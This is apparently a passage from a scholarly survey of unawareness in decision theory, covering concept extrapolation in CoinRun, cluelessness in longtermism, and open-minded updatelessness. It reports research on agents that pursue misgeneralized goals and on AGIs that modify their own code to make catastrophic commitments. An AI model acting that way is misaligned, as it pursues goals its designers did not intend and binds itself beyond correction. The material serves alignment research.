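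The company began with image classification. Its benchmark uses pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad." A system trained on these pictures could be learning to read the faces or the words, and it cannot tell which until it sees a smiling face with "sad" written on it. The task is then to notice that the expression and the word no longer match, and to produce more than one candidate for what the training labels referred to.

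Armstrong told Filan he had learned from the work that the candidates depend on the unlabeled data the system sees later. In an even simpler task, each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use hundreds, since any curve of either digit is enough to give the right answer. The unlabeled data narrows these down. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If it saw images that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it would settle on different features.

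Filan objected that the candidate extrapolations can directly conflict. Suppose you want your bank balance to be high. One extrapolation is that you always want it high. Another is that you want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low from then on. After that point the two are exact opposites, so no cautious compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore such sudden reversals unless something in your behavior hints at one, just as scientists ignore similar hypotheses about nature. He conceded that combining candidates doesn't really work when they are directly opposed. His reply is reasonable for artificial examples like this one, but it requires the agent to judge well which hypotheses are artificial, which is the same problem that natural refactorings were supposed to solve.

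The next test used CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents tended to miss it and run skillfully to the end of the level. This happened less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later handle coins anywhere in it.

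Varying the training data works only if the designers know in advance which features might stop occurring together. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that doesn't change the training levels. The standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right, and again learned the wrong goal. Another agent used ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). It trained on the same kind of levels and kept learning in the test levels, though it received no information about rewards there. By comparing the new situations with those it knew to be rewarded or unrewarded, it produced two candidate rewards. A single bit of extra information determined which one it should pursue. A "prudent" version didn't get this bit and maximized the average of the two candidates.

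The ACE agent went back for the coin when the standard agent stayed stuck, which is good evidence that it was pursuing the coin rather than the end of the level. ACE followed the procedure Armstrong had proposed in 2020, in which an agent notices that a reward has splintered and then asks a question or hedges, and the procedure worked in this game. But the test was small, with only two plausible goals, and they were not opposed in the way Filan had worried about. The agent also saw the same kind of picture throughout, so the test is closer to the commenter's example of white cats than to a physicist losing the concept of an atom.

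### Splintering beside the theory of unawareness

Neither De Blanc's paper nor Armstrong's 2020 text cites the economists' work on unawareness, though both read as though they might owe something to it. De Blanc's reference list has one entry, an introduction to AIXI. He wrote two years before Karni and Vierø's first paper on reverse Bayesianism, but five years after Heifetz, Meier and Schipper published their model of many state spaces.

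Armstrong could have used both. The works he named in 2020 are mostly from AI research, such as AIXI, inverse reward design and a method for learners that recognize when they don't know an answer. The technical companion adds Karl Popper's axioms for conditional probability. In 2021 he discussed a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, but it was about whether rational people can have different priors. He came closest to the philosophers of awareness growth when he pointed to the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, which let a theorist build preferences from events without describing whole worlds.

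The close resemblance therefore looks like coincidence. All three constructions use a map from the new description of the world to the old one.

| Map from new to old | Does every new state have an old counterpart? | What the map carries over | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections in Heifetz, Meier and Schipper | Yes, exactly one | Probabilities | How to divide an old state's probability among its new versions |
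| φ in de Blanc | Yes, though it may be spread over several | Utilities | Nothing, since every new state gets a score |
| q in Armstrong's 2020 text | No, only those in E*₀ | Predictions and rewards | The reward outside E*₀ |

The 2021 version of Armstrong's theory contains the economists' rule as a special case. If every new environment corresponds to exactly one old environment, his two inequalities both hold only if the probability of each old environment equals the sum of the probabilities of its new versions. The same sum gave 2/3 in Schipper's example with two propositions.

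Reverse Bayesianism also fits into the 2020 definition. If Q*₀ equals Q exactly, the probability of E₁ given "E₁ or E₂" doesn't change, so the ratio between the probabilities of two incompatible possibilities stays the same. But Armstrong requires only that Q*₀ be at least as good as Q, so an agent that moves from Newton's physics to Einstein's may keep the old ratios or correct them. Steele and Stefánsson want the same freedom for the same example. Armstrong doesn't give a rule for how large the correction should be.

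Both theories have trouble with expansion. Suppose the new model contains an environment that has no counterpart in the old one. By the second of the 2021 inequalities, its probability can be no greater than that of the empty set, so it is zero if it is defined. Conditionalization had the same zero-credence problem. Armstrong avoids it by adding a step he calls an improvement, in which the agent replaces Q with something better. His slides for a talk on "Generalised" models describe most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement, but also say that improvements do not fit into the formalism, which they list as a shortcoming. Reverse Bayesianism likewise does not specify the new credence.

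For real systems, de Blanc expects programmers to specify a family of ontologies, over which the agent has a probability distribution, and to translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. This plan avoids the problem of unawareness by assuming that the family includes the true ontology. The agent may be uncertain which ontology is right, but it is aware of every one its programmers included. If the true ontology is missing, the method provides no translation of the utility function into it.

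The theory of unawareness offers little help with goals. Karni and Vierø assume that preferences over the old states stay fixed, which is sensible for a doctor who thinks of a third disease. An ontological crisis puts this assumption in doubt, because the old preferences may no longer refer to anything definite.

Armstrong's treatment of rewards also has a limitation. His equation fixes R* everywhere inside E*₀, so exact refactorings can disagree only about new environments. When an old environment splits into finer ones, each inherits the old reward. Suppose a system that fills tanks for a hospital gets a reward for every liter of gas it delivers, and then learns to distinguish oxygen from nitrogen. Under the equation, a liter of nitrogen is still worth as much as a liter of oxygen, but the people who set the reward would surely want to revise it. Requiring only approximate agreement with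 the old reward allows for small revisions, and this would be a large one. Learning finer distinctions is often how people discover that they had been valuing the wrong thing, and the definition of a refactoring doesn't allow for that.

The two theories could be useful to the same agent. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to the next object being a rube and 0.4 to its being a blegg. It then becomes aware of furry red cubes and gives them 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism lowers the other two probabilities to 0.54 and 0.36, but doesn't determine whether a furry red cube counts as a rube. Armstrong's theory shows that the reward has splintered. The next object is worth 0.64 on average if the reward is for red objects, and 0.54 if it is for smooth ones. The difference is the 0.1 given to furry red cubes. If the agent had given them 0.001, asking a human which reward was intended would hardly be worth the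 human's time. Neither theory determines what probability the agent should give the new possibility.

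## 2021 to 2024: Unawareness enters the debate on cluelessness

The missing probability matters most to someone who judges actions by all their consequences, however remote. Since at least 2000, philosophers have argued about whether such a person can ever know what to do. They call the difficulty cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two actions has better consequences overall. Until 2021, they mostly discussed consequences that people can already think of.

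### Cluelessness about effects we can name

Suppose a barista gives you a dollar too little in change, and you wonder whether to go back through the line to ask for it. *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) uses this example to show how a trivial choice can change who is born. Going back delays a few people by a few seconds, which can change when they conceive their children, and so which children they have. After enough generations, almost everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Some of these people will do great good or great harm, and you can't tell which choice leads to which people.

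Greaves called this simple cluelessness in *Cluelessness* (2016) and thought it was harmless. For every story in which going back leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which staying put does. The remote effects cancel out in expectation, so you can decide based on the dollar and the annoyance to the people in line.

She used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where you have some reason to think that one action's remote effects are better than another's, some reason to think that they are worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. For example, giving away malaria nets saves children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and that could help or harm later generations. There are real arguments on each side, and they aren't symmetrical, so you can't assume that they cancel out.

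Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) used imprecise credences to show how serious cluelessness is. Suppose a donation does 10 units of good directly, and its effect on population will eventually be worth either 1,000 or −1,000. If the evidence only narrows the probability of the good effect to between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value of donating ranges from −190 to 210. Mogensen considered the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in your set. In this example, the rule permits both donating and keeping the money. Doubling the direct benefit moves the range only to between −180 and 220, so both are still permitted. He argued that a donor who cares about the far future may be unable to say that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better choice than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes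 to seriously ill children.

Nick Bostrom had come closer to the idea of unawareness with what he called crucial considerations. Taking one into account would overturn your view of what to aim for. In a 2014 talk, he gave the example of deciding whether to vote. One candidate is better, so you should vote. But a single vote almost never changes the result, so perhaps you shouldn't bother. But the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of changing it may be worth an hour of your time. Each new consideration reverses the previous conclusion, and you have no guarantee that you have reached the last one.

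### Roussos's argument

In June 2021 Joe Roussos, who later developed a two-stage account of awareness growth, gave a talk called "Unawareness for Longtermists." *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) defines longtermism as the thesis that in a large class of decisions, the best thing we can do is what is best for the long-term future. Roussos argued that we are probably unaware of the most significant long-run effects of our actions.

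Unawareness goes further than complex cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, a donor who worries about population growth has a list of her donation's effects but doesn't know how to weigh them. If the effects that matter most are missing from her list, she could weigh everything on it perfectly and still have no idea whether her donation does more good than harm.

Roussos thought the problem depends on how much you are trying to take into account. GiveWell, which recommends charities, compares programs largely by their near-term effects on particular groups of people. It may overlook some effects, but they are unlikely to be more important than the ones it measures. Someone who considers the effects on everyone who will ever live can't be confident of that.

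To illustrate the worry, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. They would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be in much the same position now.

Thorstad was concerned with unawareness of actions rather than outcomes. He argued that people may never think of the actions that would help the far future most, and that this is one reason longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. Greaves and MacAskill deny that this threatens longtermism, and they seem right, since an action you can't think of is arguably not one you can choose. Unawareness of outcomes is harder to dismiss because it affects the actions you can choose.

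### How a new outcome reverses a decision

In an *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni suggested a real example of this change of mind. He guessed that many people who care about animals thought persuading others to eat less beef was clearly good, until they heard of the "small animal replacement problem." People who give up beef may eat chicken instead, and it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

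Suppose a charity is considering a campaign against beef and has thought of two outcomes. People might switch to plants, which the charity values at 8, or ignore the campaign, which it values at −4 because of the wasted money. Not running the campaign is worth 0. The charity gives the first outcome a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25, so the campaign looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5.

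Then someone at the charity thinks of chicken. The charity values that outcome at −20. By reverse Bayesianism, the two old outcomes keep their ratio of three to one, so the expected value given that one of them happens is still 5. If c is the probability of a switch to chicken, the new expected value is

(1 − c) × 5 − c × 20.

| Probability of a switch to chicken | Expected value of the campaign |
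|---|---|
| Not yet considered | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −7.5 |

The campaign does more harm than good in expectation if c is above 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine c, so the charity could follow the rule exactly and still not know whether to run the campaign.

In this example, the new outcome changes the decision only if it is fairly likely, but a much smaller probability may be enough when the far future is at stake. If the new outcome were worth −5 million, a probability of just over one in a million would change the decision. Someone who cares about all consequences therefore can't ignore unconceived outcomes just because each is improbable.

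### Expecting a discovery you cannot name

The charity could have suspected that it was missing something before it thought of chicken. Steele and Stefánsson discuss agents in this position in the later part of their book. They think these agents can reasonably expect their awareness to grow, even though they can't say what they will discover. For example, people go to film festivals partly to find out about directors or genres they have never heard of, and they can easily compare going with staying home.

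If you have often overlooked something important in unfamiliar or very complicated situations, you should expect to do so again in similar ones. The main example is new technology. In the late 1960s, when scientists first sent information between computers the size of small houses, most people could not foresee pocket-sized computers with access to most of human knowledge.

Steele and Stefánsson apply this to solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to combat climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome she can describe, but still decide against it because of what she can't describe. They represent this with their modest, "subjective" version of the catch-all, which gets a probability and a utility like any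 other proposition. They give no figures, but the calculation can be illustrated with made-up ones. Suppose going ahead is better than refusing by an average of 5 units of utility across the outcomes she can describe, and she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2. She should refuse if going ahead would be more than 20 units worse than refusing when the catch-all is true.

Caution about the unknown is therefore compatible with maximizing expected utility. If the policy-maker's preferences are coherent, an observer can also infer from her refusal how bad she takes the catch-all to be. But this doesn't help her decide how bad she *should* take it to be. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she decide by looking at how earlier technologies turned out. If their unforeseen effects were mostly harmful, she has a reason to give the catch-all a negative utility. The economists Simon Grant and John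 Quiggin had already proposed similar inductive reasoning in 2013.

The method of working backwards also fails if the agent suspects that every outcome she can describe would split further, according to some property she hasn't thought of. The method needs her to have preferences about some fully described outcomes, for comparison with the catch-all, and in this case she has no such outcomes to compare.

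Steele and Stefánsson also propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. If you expect to gain awareness, and nothing else will happen to you in the meantime, your credence in a proposition now should equal the credence you expect to have later. In their example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give sun and cloud 0.4 each and leave 0.2 for some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You might think that once you realize what this third possibility is, your credence in it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. These average to 0.2, so 0.2 is the right credence now. But if you thought it equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, you should raise it to 0.4 today, since your later self will know everything you know and more. The principle doesn't apply if something else, such as a mind-altering drug, would distort your later judgment.

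Under a parallel principle for preferences, if the charity expects that it would turn against the campaign once it had thought of more outcomes, it should turn against it now. This is sensible for an agent who can predict which way her opinions will change. But Steele and Stefánsson limit the principle for credences to cases in which the expected later credence is well defined, and a person who is clueless about the far future may not have a well-defined expectation of what she would think once she had thought of more outcomes.

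### Putting a value on the unknown

Greaves and MacAskill make two replies to the worry about unawareness. The first is that failing to draw a finer distinction is like failing to know which possibility is true. Both can lead you to a choice you would later regret without making that choice irrational given what you knew. The second is that you can assign a probability and a value to a catch-all for the possibilities you haven't thought of. Becoming aware of what it contains may change your calculations later, but your decision today can still be rational.

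Roussos objected that supporters of the catch-all don't explain how to value it. Most of the earlier literature was about its probability. But the charity can't use a catch-all probability of 0.2 to make its decision until it also knows whether the unknown outcomes are good or bad.

Unknown benefits and harms may not cancel out as they do in simple cluelessness, because the reasons to expect harm and the reasons to expect benefit don't seem to match. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen effects are often harmful. But people may find it easier to think of reasons against acting than for it, in which case the considerations they have missed would tend to favor action. If this is right, the catch-all is itself a case of complex cluelessness. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 0.2 and its value could be anything from −100 to 100. If the known outcomes have an expected value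 of 5, the campaign's expected value lies between −16 and 24. Doubling the value of the known outcomes would only move this range to between −12 and 28.

Past cases could narrow the range if they were similar enough. Economists and climate scientists have made some successful forecasts decades ahead, and a few people, such as the framers of the US constitution, have had a lasting influence. But predicting the temperature in 30 years is much easier than predicting whether an action will be good for everyone who ever lives. We also can't check whether past judgments of this second kind were right, since most of the consequences haven't happened yet.

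The argument from unawareness uses the concepts of unawareness and the catch-all, but makes little use of the formal rules. Reverse Bayesianism applies only once a new possibility has come to mind, whereas the longtermist has to choose before then, and the possibility may never come to mind. The argument also applies the theory to a much larger problem. A doctor who has missed a disease may find it in the next test result, and she knows what a cure would look like, while a longtermist may have missed something about people or minds that won't exist for thousands of years. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) included a section on "Cluelessness, Unawareness, and Deep Uncertainty."

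### Whether extinction escapes the problem

Greaves and MacAskill's main strategy for influencing the far future is to affect which persistent state the world ends up in. A persistent state is one that tends to last a very long time once the world is in it. Extinction is the clearest example. Most effects of an action may fade or become impossible to trace, but preventing extinction makes a difference for as long as people survive afterward. On this view, we can know that the next million years are worth having without foreseeing their details.

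In a joint project with Karim Jebari, Roussos argued that this conclusion is premature, at least for efforts to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). In their view, many existential risks have such tiny probabilities that even an unlikely side effect of an effort may pose a larger risk than the one the effort is meant to reduce. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but somebody could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. If this adds a two-in-a-million chance of extinction, the system increases the overall risk.

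This is a good answer for asteroids, but it seems weaker for larger risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet, and about one in ten from AI that doesn't share human goals. Even so, the benefit of an effort depends on how much of the risk it removes. A project that cut Ord's figure for AI by a thousandth of its value would lower the risk by one in 10,000, and a side effect could plausibly outweigh that. The comparison also doesn't establish cluelessness by itself. If we knew the harmful side effects outweighed the benefits, we would have good reason not to go ahead. We are clueless only if we can't tell how large the side effects are, or whether they are good or bad.

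Critics of longtermism have since pressed another weakness in the reply from persistence, which is that a lasting state isn't necessarily good. Whether human survival makes the universe better depends on what our descendants do, including to animals and perhaps to digital minds, and we may have missed the most important considerations here too. Longtermists who are unsure whether survival is good could try to prevent other lasting outcomes, such as a permanent totalitarian government. But this would probably also change the chance of extinction, so they would still need to know whether survival is good. They could instead leave the hard questions to wiser successors, but giving our descendants more power is clearly good only if we have reason to expect them to use it well.

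Some evidence could overcome the problem without requiring a list of the unknown outcomes, though nobody has found any. Suppose we discovered that civilizations that would do more harm than good nearly always die out before they industrialize. Ours has already industrialized, so we would have good reason to think its survival is worth protecting, even if we knew nothing else about its future.

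## 2023: Open-minded updatelessness and commitments made too early

In July 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin published *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post about what an agent should do when it has committed to a plan and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed its commitment. This is difficult because a commitment is of little use unless the agent will keep it even after learning something that makes it want to stop. They wanted to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, from making catastrophic commitments. The post builds on updatelessness and commitment races, two ideas that people on the LessWrong forum had discussed for years.

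### Deciding from the prior

Suppose Omega, who can predict perfectly what people will do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks you for the $100. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* credits this puzzle, called counterfactual mugging, to Vladimir Nesov in March 2009.

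If you reason from what you now know, you refuse, because paying gets you nothing. But if Omega had asked you before the toss, you would have agreed, because a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. According to LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, both have this inconsistency. An AI system that follows either has a reason to modify itself so that it will pay, and modifying itself is risky.

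An updateless agent pays without any modification. Wei Dai proposed the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which has its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. Before looking at any input, the agent considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs and calculates

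EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum runs over the ways E that events could unfold. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent picks the mapping with the highest total. When an input arrives, the agent only has to look up the output.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, since its mapping can give different outputs for different inputs. But it never uses what it sees to recalculate which mapping is best. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that the theory is called "updateless" because learning that the coin landed tails doesn't affect the decision. The choice of mapping therefore depends on the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with. If the prior leaves out a possibility, the agent chooses its mapping without considering that possibility, and has decided in advance not to choose again.

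### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that any agents who choose purely by expected consequences can end up in contests like this. They will threaten others who seem likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves, whatever led to those threats. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

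Whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it makes its own, not on clock time. It can learn about some of them by predicting what another agent will do.

All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, while the other judges by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical rule for dividing the gains from a deal. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

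He considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AGI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, and could convince others more easily than a person could that it would carry it out. He thought commitment races might be a big problem, but he wasn't certain.

Kokotajlo compared going updateless to making a bunch of commitments all at once. When he first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless, and he was later glad that he had no way to commit himself. An AGI, however, might be able to commit itself. Macé and colleagues worried that the race to make commitments would push an early AGI into becoming updateless while its prior was still missing important hypotheses. For example, it might never have thought of some attitude to fairness held by the agents it bargains with.

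In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from ending in disaster.

### Alice and the predictor

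Macé and colleagues develop their argument through a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that can foresee exactly what she will do. Alice sees the predictor's move before she makes hers. If the predictor swerves and she dares (drives straight on), she gets 0, her best possible result. If the predictor dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

A policy specifies what Alice does if the predictor swerves and what she does if it dares. Under the policy dd, she dares in both cases, and under ds, she dares only if the predictor swerves. Her other two policies have her swerve when the predictor swerves, and they never do better than these.

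A normal predictor makes its best response to the policy it foresees. It swerves against dd, which gives Alice 0, and dares against ds, which gives her −1. If Alice waited to choose until the predictor had dared, she would swerve, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor would foresee this and dare. An updateless Alice instead chooses dd at the outset and gets 0.

Now suppose Alice knows that some predictors are "crazy," meaning that they dare whatever her policy is. If p(C) is her prior probability that she faces a crazy predictor, her two policies are worth

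U(dd) = (1 − p(C)) × 0 + p(C) × (−10) = −10p(C)

U(ds) = −1.

She should swerve when the predictor dares if p(C) is greater than 1/10, and otherwise she should always dare.

A crazy predictor can be rational and prefer a crash to backing down, perhaps because evolution gave it that preference. The label also covers predictors that dare by mistake or because they wrongly expected Alice to swerve. Macé and colleagues admit that a crazy predictor may be quite unlikely in this game. They think similar surprises are more plausible in bargaining, where the other side may have made a commitment based on a fairness principle that the agent has never considered.

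Updatelessness can be harmful when p(C) is low. If p(C) is 1/20, always daring has an expected value of −0.5, so Alice adopts that policy. If she then sees the predictor dare, she can infer that it is crazy, since a normal predictor would have swerved. She still dares and crashes into it, because daring was the best policy according to her prior.

### When the idea arrives during the game

Suppose instead that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to always dare because she is sure the predictor will then swerve. But the predictor dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her aware of crazy predictors, though they note that she could have thought of another explanation, such as her senses deceiving her.

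In a standard game, Alice's history would be what she has seen and done. Here it also includes what she is aware of, so she has three possible histories.

| History | What the predictor does | Types of predictor Alice is aware of |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Swerves | Normal |
| h₂ | Dares | Normal |
| h₃ | Dares | Normal and crazy |

Alice never reaches h₂, because seeing the predictor dare always makes her think of crazy predictors, which takes her to h₃. But h₂ is the situation she imagines at the start, when she plans how to respond to a dare.

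Her policy now has three letters, one for each history. If a normal predictor foresees ddd, it swerves, and Alice never thinks of crazy predictors. If it foresees dds, it dares, because it knows she will reach h₃ and swerve.

A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan even when its awareness grows. Alice would dare, as though crazy predictors had never occurred to her. This makes her consistent over time, but it binds her to a prior that she knows left out something important. The approach also isn't always well defined, because the plan doesn't specify what to do if the agent discovers a rule that forbids one of its moves. Macé and colleagues think this problem is manageable, since the agent could follow the closest policy that is still possible, or be open-minded only in such cases.

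An open-minded agent replaces its prior whenever its awareness grows. The new prior is the one it now thinks it should have had at "time 0," the point from which it decided to be updateless, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. Under ex-ante (before the event) optimal open-minded updatelessness, or EA-OMU, the agent then switches to the policy that looks best from the new prior, choosing among those consistent with its past actions.

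The dare gives Alice the idea of a crazy predictor, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that she is facing one, as she would if she were learning from it in the ordinary way. If she decides that she should have started with a p(C) of 1/20, she still dares at h₃ and crashes into any crazy predictor she meets. If she decides that she should have given each type of predictor an equal chance, p(C) is 1/2 and always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

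Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should choose this number. They call the equal split unrealistic and suggest she might consider how evolution could have shaped the agents she bargains with. Their framework requires the agent to already have a method for setting priors. The result of the game depends on this method, because Alice's policy changes when her new probability crosses 1/10.

### Why Alice can't have both

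If Alice's new prior gives crazy predictors a probability of 1/5, her policy under EA-OMU is dds. A normal predictor foresees this and dares in order to make her aware of crazy predictors, and she swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0 against the same predictor.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain from making it aware of something in this way. Their definition requires that the adversary's best policy increase the agent's awareness. It also requires that the policies that then look best to the agent do worse against that adversary than the ones that looked best before, with both sets judged from the agent's new awareness state.

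Alice could avoid exploitation by being closed-minded. Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU) is a compromise in which the agent follows EA-OMU unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew, which in this game means always daring.

| Alice's approach | Response to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value if p(C) is 1/5 |
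|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| EA-OMU | Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| UE-OMU | Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |

With EA-OMU, Alice does 1 worse against a normal predictor and 9 better against a crazy one. EA-OMU has the highest expected value by her new prior, so to follow the best policy overall, she has to let normal predictors exploit her. Macé and colleagues prefer it for this reason and think that UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. A UE-OMU agent crashes when it meets a crazy predictor, even though it knows it may be facing one and thinks its own policy is bad.

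They claim that an agent can't always be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. The game of Chicken proves this by counterexample. If the new p(C) is greater than 1/10, the only ex-ante optimal policy is dds, which is exploitable, and the only unexploitable policy is ddd. If the new p(C) is less than 1/10, ddd is both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable.

"Open-minded updatelessness" doesn't prove anything about how often such conflicts occur, and its definitions are informal. A footnote roughly describes when to expect one, but no theorem gives exact conditions. An adversary must be able to reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favor, and this change must hurt the agent when the adversary is present but help it on average across all the cases the agent now considers possible. The example also relies on a perfect predictor that is aware of everything, including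 which idea its move will put in Alice's head.

### Games with several trees

Macé and colleagues use generalized extensive-form games to represent Alice's changing view of the game. They say they could also use them to make the definition of EA-OMU rigorous, but they don't do so. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed these games in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (2009), a version of which appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2013.

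An ordinary extensive-form game is a tree that branches at every move. An information set is a group of points in the tree that a player can't tell apart when it is her turn. Heifetz and colleagues use a family of trees. The largest contains every path the game could actually take, and each smaller tree contains only the paths that some player can conceive of at some point. In the version of Chicken with unawareness, the larger tree has both types of predictor and the smaller one has only the normal type.

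A player's information set can be in a smaller tree than the one in which the game is actually played. Schipper (2023) explains in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* that the information set therefore determines both which game trees she is aware of and which points she considers possible. Another rule prevents her from foreseeing thoughts that her current tree cannot represent, even if the next move will give her one.

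Heifetz and colleagues use an example about concerts to show why deleting the missing moves from an ordinary tree isn't enough. Two friends want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky. If they go to one of these together, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they split up, both get nothing. There is also a Mozart concert, which would be his best choice whatever she did. If they both went, she would get 2.

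Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town and he can get there only if she lends him her car. If she doesn't lend it, she gives up a result worth 2, so he can infer that she is hoping for 3, which she can get only from Bach. He therefore goes to the Bach concert. Now suppose the Mozart concert is nearby, but he has never heard of it and she doesn't tell him. He can't go in this case either, but he learns nothing from her silence because he doesn't know she had anything to tell him. He might choose either of the other two concerts.

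Unawareness of a possibility can't be represented by giving it a probability of zero either. In another of their examples, an expert sees whether the world is in state 0 or state 1 and recommends the matching policy. The expert shares the decision maker's interests and would lose a lot by lying. Suppose the decision maker knows of state 1 but gives it a probability of zero. If the expert recommends policy 1, the only explanation is that the world is in state 1, so the decision maker follows the advice. A decision maker who has never conceived of state 1 concludes that the expert is being irrational and sticks with policy 0.

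The surprising advice could also make the decision maker think of a new state, but it might be the wrong one. If the expert's interests are opposed to the decision maker's in that state, the decision maker will ignore good advice. Alice is lucky because the predictor's dare makes her think of a type of predictor that really exists.

### What the borrowed ideas contribute

The two trees make it clear that Alice's choice at h₃ is part of her policy before she can think about it, though the story could be told without them. A strategy in one of these games covers every information set a player might reach, including those she can't yet conceive of, so Heifetz and colleagues say that she doesn't necessarily "own" her full strategy at the beginning. A normal predictor can exploit Alice only because it foresees what she will do at h₃, which she couldn't have planned herself.

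Macé and colleagues kept the game trees of Heifetz and colleagues but replaced their method of solving the game. Heifetz and colleagues avoid equilibrium because it is hard to see how players could have settled expectations about what happens after a complete surprise. They instead use a form of rationalizability, in which players choose strategies that are best given some reasonable belief about the others, and try to make sense of one another's earlier moves. If an opponent makes a player aware of something, the player should ask why the opponent did it and what they will do next. An updateless Alice learns of a new possibility from the predictor's move but doesn't use the move to work out which type of predictor she is facing.

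In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), Halpern and Rêgo present an alternative model. They define a generalized Nash equilibrium and show that every game in their framework has one. They also extend the framework to players who know that others may have moves they themselves haven't thought of. Alice doesn't suspect this at the start. Macé and colleagues say that modeling an agent's beliefs about its own future awareness would require more machinery than they use.

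The term "open-minded" comes from Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, but the argument uses little else from it. In their account, a scientist starts with a catch-all hypothesis and takes each new theory out of it. Alice has no catch-all in the game, and she doesn't have to keep any of her old opinions when she chooses a new prior.

Reverse Bayesianism appears only in an appendix, as one possible way to choose the new prior. Macé and colleagues find it plausible at first sight, but cite the objections of Mahtani and of Steele and Stefánsson, who deny that it holds in general. They would prefer a procedure that sets a prior for any awareness state, such as one that favors simple hypotheses, but concede that this would often take too much computation. Reverse Bayesianism couldn't have helped Alice, because she had only one hypothesis about the predictor's type. There was no ratio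 to preserve, so any value of p(C) satisfies the rule.

So the problem and a way to represent it come from the literature on unawareness, while the solution comes from the literature on updatelessness. Macé and colleagues did borrow directly from the work on unawareness, however, and they thank Schipper for comments.

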